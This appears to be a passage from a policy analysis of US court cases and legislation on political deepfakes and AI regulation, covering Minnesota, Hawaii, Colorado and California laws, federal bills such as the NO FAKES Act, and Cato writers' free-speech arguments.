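Franson had standing because she shared the video without any label. The state argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even unlabeled. But its own expert had testified that users often cannot tell deepfakes from real videos, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had found this one realistic. Franson had arguably committed a crime by sharing a video that Kohls had posted legally. This partly supports Skorup's worry about people who merely reshare a clip, although a prosecutor would still have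 to prove what they knew and intended.

Franson lost because she asked for the injunction more than sixteen months after the ban passed. She gave the 2024 amendments as the reason for her timing, but Colloton wrote that they had not changed the basic prohibition. She can still seek a permanent injunction, and Kohls can offer new evidence of his standing.

The trial court's ruling on delay has already hurt another challenger. On July 29, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Minnesota's new ban on AI "nudification", three days before it took effect. The *xAI TRO Order* (2026) cites Provinzino's decision in refusing immediate relief, although xAI had waited less than three months. Opponents of a new speech law in Minnesota now have good reason to sue at once, but a credible threat is hardest to show before anyone has enforced the law.

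### The dispute over labeled parody

In March 2026, Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the three judges applied the wrong test. Under Supreme Court precedent, speakers have standing if a law "arguably" prohibits what they plan to say, but the judges asked whether Minnesota's law actually prohibited it. The petition names six other federal appeals courts that follow the more lenient rule. It also points out that the word "parody" appeared in the YouTube title but not in the video, and that a written label cannot change how realistic a recording is.

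Two legal groups supported the request in the Southeastern Legal Foundation's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They argue that "realistic" refers to technical quality, not humor, since the same definition excludes human impersonators. In their view, the judges either misunderstood the word or quietly added a parody exception to save the law from a constitutional problem.

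Ellison's side defends the narrower reading of the law. *Kohls v. Ellison*, a summary by States United, which represented him without charge on appeal, describes the law as aimed at clearly deceptive material. It adds that Provinzino found the law does not cover clearly unbelievable content, such as parody or satire.

The Eighth Circuit's reading of the statute is plausible, because the definition depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a viewer who sees the word "parody" has a reason not to believe the video. The challengers have the better argument about standing, because a prosecutor could reasonably read the law differently. Minnesota courts, which would hear any prosecution, do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of state law.

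The decision also does little for deadpan satirists who don't want to label their work. Minnesota prescribes no wording or text size, but satirists who want to be safe there now have to add roughly the kind of label California tried to require.

The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing. The trial court has paused the case while it considers coordinating it with a similar lawsuit by X.

### X Corp. v. Ellison

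X sued in 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law violates the Constitution and that Section 230 overrides it. The court postponed the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided Kohls's appeal but allowed the Section 230 claim to proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

On December 2, 2025, Provinzino refused to rule for X on that claim because X, like Kohls, had not shown standing. The statute requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had offered no evidence that it ever distributes deepfakes for that purpose. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted this in court. X's filings also failed to show that it had ever received a report of a deepfake through its own technology or its outside partners, according to a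 passage that law professor Goldman quotes in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*. Goldman sees the ruling as part of a trend of courts tolerating harmful state regulation.

The reasoning is fairly reassuring for platforms, though, because the Minnesota law, unlike California's AB 2655, requires a purpose that a company hosting millions of other people's posts will rarely have. Courts in Minnesota may therefore never need to address the argument about publishers and distributors that Cato made in the Ninth Circuit.

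### Rulings in Hawaii, Montana and Vermont

Satirists could challenge Hawaii's law in court more easily, even though it had a similar realism test. Act 191 covered political ads that showed someone saying or doing something they never said or did, if a reasonable viewer would believe it. From February of each election year through the general election, it banned distributing such ads in reckless disregard of the risk that they would harm a candidate or change how people voted. A first offense could bring 30 days in jail.

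The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics to several thousand followers, sued in June 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that O'Brien wanted to post, among other things, an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green. The image shows how hard it is to separate satire from deception. Voters who know that Green is a Democrat would probably see the joke, but others might not, and EPIC thinks states may punish fabricated endorsements.

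Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the satirists on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to apply again. Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds her, requires only an arguable reading of the law for standing. She agreed that Hawaii has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but found the law too broad, according to *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The Washington Times (2026) quotes her finding that the law discriminated by content and speaker. Mendez had reached much the same conclusions in California.

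In Montana, a political committee led by former legislator Dan Bartel faced three complaints over AI-generated mailers. Just before a federal hearing in August 2026, the Commissioner of Political Practices decided that the mailers were satire and announced the dismissal of all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Despite this concession, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee in September and found that Montana's law violated the First Amendment, as Hansen reported. Unlike Bartel's committee, which had already faced complaints, Kohls could point only to a possible prosecution in Minnesota.

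The same month, a judge blocked the Vermont attorney general's investigation into a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. Cato was not a party to any of these lawsuits or to the Colorado case.

### Colorado's required wording

Colorado's 2024 law, House Bill 24-1147, requires a disclaimer on deepfakes of candidates during the 90 days before a general election. The disclaimer must tell viewers that someone edited the image, audio or video and that what it shows "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Its text must be about as large as any other text in the item, and the file's metadata must identify the AI tool. The law exempts satire, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's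 deepfake disclosure law*.

Kipp, a Democrat running for reelection, had sponsored the bill that put Proposition NN on the November 2026 ballot. The measure lets the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund and spend it on schools. In June, the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank in Colorado that opposed the measure, posted a 45-second video of an AI-generated Kipp as a grocery cashier. She refuses to give a customer change and says management has decided to keep it for education. A small caption appears for about three seconds: "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

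Kipp complained to the secretary of state's office on August 5, 90 days before the election. She called it "disturbing and wrong" to use a deepfake of someone without consent. The state's Elections Division pursued the complaint and argued that the video was political advocacy, not satire, and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. Reason's *Why Politicians Love Anti-Deepfake Laws* (2026), an opinion essay by Trace Mitchell and Adam Thierer, who are not at Cato, adds that the state defended its position by saying the Institute "is not Saturday Night Live".

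These arguments are weak. Political satire usually takes a side, and groups other than comedy shows can make jokes. The video also mocked something identifiable, a measure Kipp had sponsored, by comparing it to keeping a customer's change.

On November 19, hearing officer Macon Cowles dismissed the complaint. He agreed that the caption was too small and too brief to satisfy the law, but found the video exempt as satire or parody, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). The statute doesn't define either term, so he had to decide what they covered.

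Kipp cannot refile the complaint, but the dismissal may not be final. In a separate case, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Procedural Order Regarding AHO's Initial Decision* explained that the deputy secretary of state may review a hearing officer's decision and does not have to accept it.

### What labels do to trust and to jokes

Inserra predicts that broad labeling rules will make viewers distrust honest material. This objection applies less to Colorado's law than to a rule that covers every use of AI, because Colorado's law applies to false depictions of candidates and its wording warns about false appearances instead of merely mentioning AI. A campaign that used AI to brighten a photograph would have no reason to add the notice.

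The Elections Division made the opposite prediction about trust, arguing that deepfakes themselves "sow confusion and distrust in government and media" and that voters need a clear notice when images and statements are not real. Cowles did not have to decide who was right, because the satire exemption was enough to dismiss the complaint.

Inserra has more support from judges on parody. Park wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke", according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). Mendez used the same phrase. Hawaii required the notice to stay on screen for the entire video, in letters at least as large as the largest text. But this is legal reasoning about a compelled message, not a measurement of how audiences react.

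The cashier video suggests that a label's wording and size matter a good deal. The Independence Institute chose to disclose its use of AI and made the disclosure another joke. Colorado's official text would have been much harder to fit into the video, since it describes an absurd scene as one that "falsely appears to be authentic". Mitchell and Thierer object that speakers must use this text even if they consider it inaccurate.

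Colorado's exemption avoids that problem for satire, but people who rely on it may not know for months whether it applies. Voters approved Proposition NN on November 3, more than two weeks before Cowles ruled. The Institute had kept the video online at least through late August and had a lawyer to defend it. Someone with fewer resources might have taken it down or never posted it. In late November, two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review in Colorado.

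## Proposals in Congress and rules on what AI systems may generate

Without a federal law on political deepfakes, national campaigns face different rules in each state. Senators have proposed a ban, a labeling rule and a right for people to control digital copies of themselves. Cato's writers object to broad federal rules for much the same reasons they object to state ones. They also oppose some laws that regulate AI systems themselves. Musk's company xAI has sued over three such laws, in Colorado, California and Minnesota, but has not yet won a contested ruling in any of them.

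### Huddleston's statements to the Senate

Huddleston sent senators two statements in the fall of 2023. The first listed ordinary ways a campaign might use AI, such as translating an ad, adding subtitles, removing a disruption from a shot or spell-checking a script. None of these deceives anyone, but broad definitions of AI would cover them, the same problem Inserra later described in Arizona. In the second, written for a Senate forum on November 8, Huddleston (2023) added that a labeling rule might even apply to a photo filter or a GIF. Voters who saw the same warning on everything would tire of it and learn little from it.

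She asked senators to consider who or what causes the harm, and whether existing law already addresses it, before passing a new law. She also pointed out that truth-in-advertising laws don't apply to political ads. A rule against AI-made falsehoods would therefore hold a cloned voice to a stricter standard than a misleading script read by an actor. Supporters of such a rule would answer that a realistic recording is more persuasive and harder to rebut.

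Huddleston expected society to develop its own norms, citing Google, which had just decided to require AI disclosures in political ads. That norm has not spread far, since most of the AI-made ads in the Wesleyan count three years later had no disclaimer. She also suggested that growing skepticism might be healthy, because people would come to treat deepfakes like spam. The risk is that people will also dismiss real recordings.

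### Three federal bills

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has led two bills on AI in elections. She introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2023 with Republican Josh Hawley and others. It would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money, with exceptions for satire and news. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which she introduced in 2024 with Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require a disclaimer on political ads created or substantially altered by AI. Klobuchar argued that voters need to know whether what they see is real. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on them. Klobuchar and her cosponsors reintroduced the ban in 2025, and neither bill has become law.

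Both bills avoid some of the problems Cato's writers describe. The labeling bill does not cover minor edits such as cropping and color correction, which addresses several of Huddleston's examples. The ban lets the candidate shown in the media sue, but not every viewer, which is one of the narrower options Mendez suggested when he struck down California's AB 2839. The ban would still be a content-based law about political speech, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

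The NO FAKES Act has advanced further in the current Congress, although it is not mainly about elections. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and cosponsor, said artists, students and "everyday Americans" all need protection from impersonation, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). In July, the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, Siler (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary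 Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*.

The NO FAKES Act could affect political deepfakes because it would cover politicians' voices and likenesses. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put a platform's possible liability at $750,000 per work and said that platforms would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. The 2025 version exempted satire and parody, but the liability would give platforms the same reason as California's AB 2655 to remove jokes that might not qualify for the exemption.

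Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so Cato's Section 230 argument against AB 2655 would not help a platform against the NO FAKES Act. Opponents of the act would have to rely on the First Amendment.

### Inserra's theory of AI regulation

Cato's concern about AI regulation extends beyond deepfake laws. In the July briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) argues that regulation narrows the range of views AI tools will express, and he describes two ways this can happen.

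The first is by protecting large companies. A licensing system or a long list of required audits costs money, which an established firm can afford and a new one often can't. Large firms may accept such rules because they keep competitors out. Users are then left with the speech policies of a few companies, and developers with more permissive policies never get started. Inserra points to a licensing framework that Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed, and to the European Union, which has only three of the world's 50 largest technology companies. The European comparison is weak evidence about AI rules, because the EU had only just passed its AI Act and Europe's technology sector had lagged for decades.

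The second way is to push developers toward official values. Someone has to define "misinformation" or "hate speech" before rules can prohibit them, and Inserra expects the definitions to cover lawful and fairly common opinions. His main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 almost always refused to generate images of white people, even when users asked for historical accuracy. He notes that Google's research on Gemini cited President Biden's executive order on AI as an authority on safety.

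Gemini is an awkward example for a paper about government regulation because Google made those choices itself, as Inserra says it had every right to do. A citation is weak evidence that Biden's order caused them. Later events better support his general worry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that July he told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Developers that want government contracts now have to consider a different set of official values.

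Inserra says companies should stop their AI products from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons, and that autonomous weapons justify extreme caution. For most other uses, he would rely on competition and much the same measures he later recommended in Arizona.

He also wants Congress to preempt state and local AI rules so that developers do not face dozens of conflicting ones. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 but did not pass it. EPIC notes that 40 state attorneys general opposed the idea. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a Trump executive order of December 2025 then created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption would spare developers the conflicting rules, but a bad national speech rule would do more harm than a bad state one, because developers could not avoid it by operating in another state.

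### How easily people can switch AI tools

Inserra is optimistic about the market because he thinks users can leave a chatbot more easily than a social network. People stay on a social network they dislike because their friends or followers are there, but a dissatisfied chatbot user can open an account with a competitor in a few minutes. He concludes that restrictive policies at large AI companies will not last, because they create demand for alternatives.

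Grok, xAI's chatbot, supports part of this prediction. People who disliked Gemini's policies could switch to Grok, which xAI described in its lawsuit against Colorado as built to answer "without regard to political correctness". But xAI is poor evidence that small companies can enter the market. It had Musk's money and access to X's users, and it merged with SpaceX in 2026.

Switching has also become harder in some respects since 2024. Chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and a user who leaves may lose that history or have to move it. Inserra expected AI tools to become more personalized, which gives users more choice but also more to lose by leaving. Many people also encounter AI inside products they use for other reasons. Inserra (2026) mentions Google's AI summaries and Grok's fact checks on X in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*. To avoid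 Grok's fact checks entirely, a person might have to leave X, where network effects are as strong as ever.

His claim therefore holds fairly well for someone who chooses a chatbot and less well for someone who receives AI output by default. It does not hold for a job applicant when the employer uses AI to screen résumés, because the applicant didn't choose the system, may not know about it and can't switch to another. Colorado's law mainly concerned people in that position.

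### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. KUNC (2026) reported that it covered AI used in decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. It also covered decisions on housing and health care. Developers of these "high-risk" systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

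A software company that sold an employer a program for ranking job applicants would have had to document the program's known risks and explain how it had tested for bias. The employer would have had to assess the program's effects regularly, tell applicants about the program, and give those rejected an explanation and a chance to appeal.

The definition exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Inserra reads this as permission for the kinds of discrimination that Colorado likes. The statute's wording was somewhat narrower than he suggests, because it exempted the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. An employer could advertise more widely to attract women, for example, but the exemption did not mention choosing among the people who applied.

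xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The complaint quoted concerns about the law that Polis and several other leading Democrats had expressed. One of them was Weiser, who had helped persuade the legislature to delay it.

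### Whether a developer's design choices are speech

Inserra argues that a developer makes expressive decisions when it selects training data, gives some sources more weight and restricts what a model will generate. He considers these decisions equivalent to those of a newspaper's editorial board. He therefore argues, relying on three Supreme Court cases, that an anti-discrimination law that interferes with them must satisfy the First Amendment.

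In *Hurley* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not use its anti-discrimination law to make the organizers of a Boston parade include a gay group. The parade was protected expression even though it combined many voices and had no single message, and Inserra applies the same reasoning to AI output. In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. In *Chiles* (2026), it ruled for a Christian counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, because the state had regulated her speech to clients based on viewpoint. Inserra thinks the diversity exemption also regulates speech based on viewpoint.

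Supporters of laws like Colorado's can answer that these laws regulate decisions, not opinions. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether it uses a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI system. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech just because it may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A score that ranks one applicant below another seems much closer to the hiring decision than to a newspaper column.

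The precedents also don't fully support Inserra's argument. Colorado had agreed in *303 Creative* that the designer's websites were expressive, but there is no such agreement about AI systems that rank applicants. *Chiles* helps him because it shows that a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by relabeling speech as professional conduct. But the counselor's treatment was entirely talk, whereas a hiring program's output leads to a decision about someone's job.

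Courts have not settled whether AI output is speech. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage that the words of Character.AI's chatbots were protected speech. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool. These doubts matter less when a developer has deliberately shaped a model to express certain values, as xAI says it did with Grok.

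Whether a state should regulate an AI system probably depends on what the system does. Colorado had a good case for regulating a program that ranks job applicants, but a much weaker one for regulating a chatbot's answers about history or race. Inserra warns that the law would create legal risk for everything from Google's summaries to Midjourney's images. That overstates the law's reach, because it generally excluded chatbots that only gave information and did not help make important decisions. But the exclusion applied only if the chatbot had a use policy that prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. This condition pushed developers toward the state's view of acceptable speech, much as Inserra feared.

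### The repeal of Colorado's law

The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, 2026. This was the Trump administration's first court action to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department relied on equal protection rather than free speech. It argued that the law pressured businesses to take race and sex into account, because a business worried about liability would adjust its AI system until differences between demographic groups disappeared.

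Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides had requested. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI has to file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The docket showed no such request by mid-November.

On May 14, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It drops the broad duties to manage discrimination risks and carry out impact assessments. It emphasizes notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions, human review and the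 correction of personal data, according to Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*.

Colorado's attorney general must define "materially influence" in regulations by the date the law takes effect, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. He scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for October 26 (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A federal proposal in July against state AI laws singled out the old Colorado law even though it had been repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

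EPIC, which supports state AI laws, says the replacement removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged and may make some or all of the company's claims moot. So no court has tested Inserra's argument, and one may never do so in this case. If xAI amends its complaint to challenge the new law, the dispute will be more about what a state can require companies to disclose, which a court in California has already considered.

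### California's training-data disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it. xAI argued that the law compels speech and tries to influence its models' output by exposing supposed bias in their training data.

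In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his decision. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it gives consumers information that helps them choose among competing models. The claim about bias came from a labor group that had supported the bill, and he saw nothing in the law itself that would censor a model because of its data.

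Courts can judge this kind of law by two main tests, both easier for the state to meet than strict scrutiny. *Zauderer* (1985) generally allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they are justified and not unduly burdensome. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, the harder test for California to meet. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under it but had not shown that it was likely to win. Later evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

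On appeal, supporters of both sides have focused on which test applies. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares them to an ingredient label and asks the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, also backs greater transparency. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control information about systems that increasingly shape public debate.

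xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Those reports required companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The source and date of a dataset are much more ordinary facts, so the ingredient-label comparison seems mostly right, although a question about which data a developer "cleaned", and why, comes closer to its editorial judgment.

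Bernal's ruling also does not reject Inserra's view that the choice of training data is expressive. A state can require a publisher to disclose some facts about its business without gaining control over what it prints. And the ruling gives little support to compulsory labels on political deepfakes, because a campaign video is not commercial speech. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on November 18, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

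### Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification"

Minnesota's new law directly prohibits AI "nudification", which means altering an image to add a realistic "intimate part" that the original did not show. Each violation carries a $500,000 penalty. xAI argued that the law restricts speech based on its content and is too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to xAI and such apps but agrees that the law is not narrowly tailored.

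After xAI failed to get immediate relief in July, the court refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. It again cited the company's delay, found no irreparable harm and said the public interest weighed "steeply" in the state's favor, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The court did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

Inserra's 2024 list of things AI companies should block does not mention fake sexual images of real people. He would presumably prefer to use harassment laws to punish people who make or spread them. Minnesota's approach puts the duty on the company that supplies the tool, which can stop many such images before anyone makes them. That duty may also lead the company to block lawful images, such as medical illustrations or nude art, because a cautious filter costs less than a single penalty.
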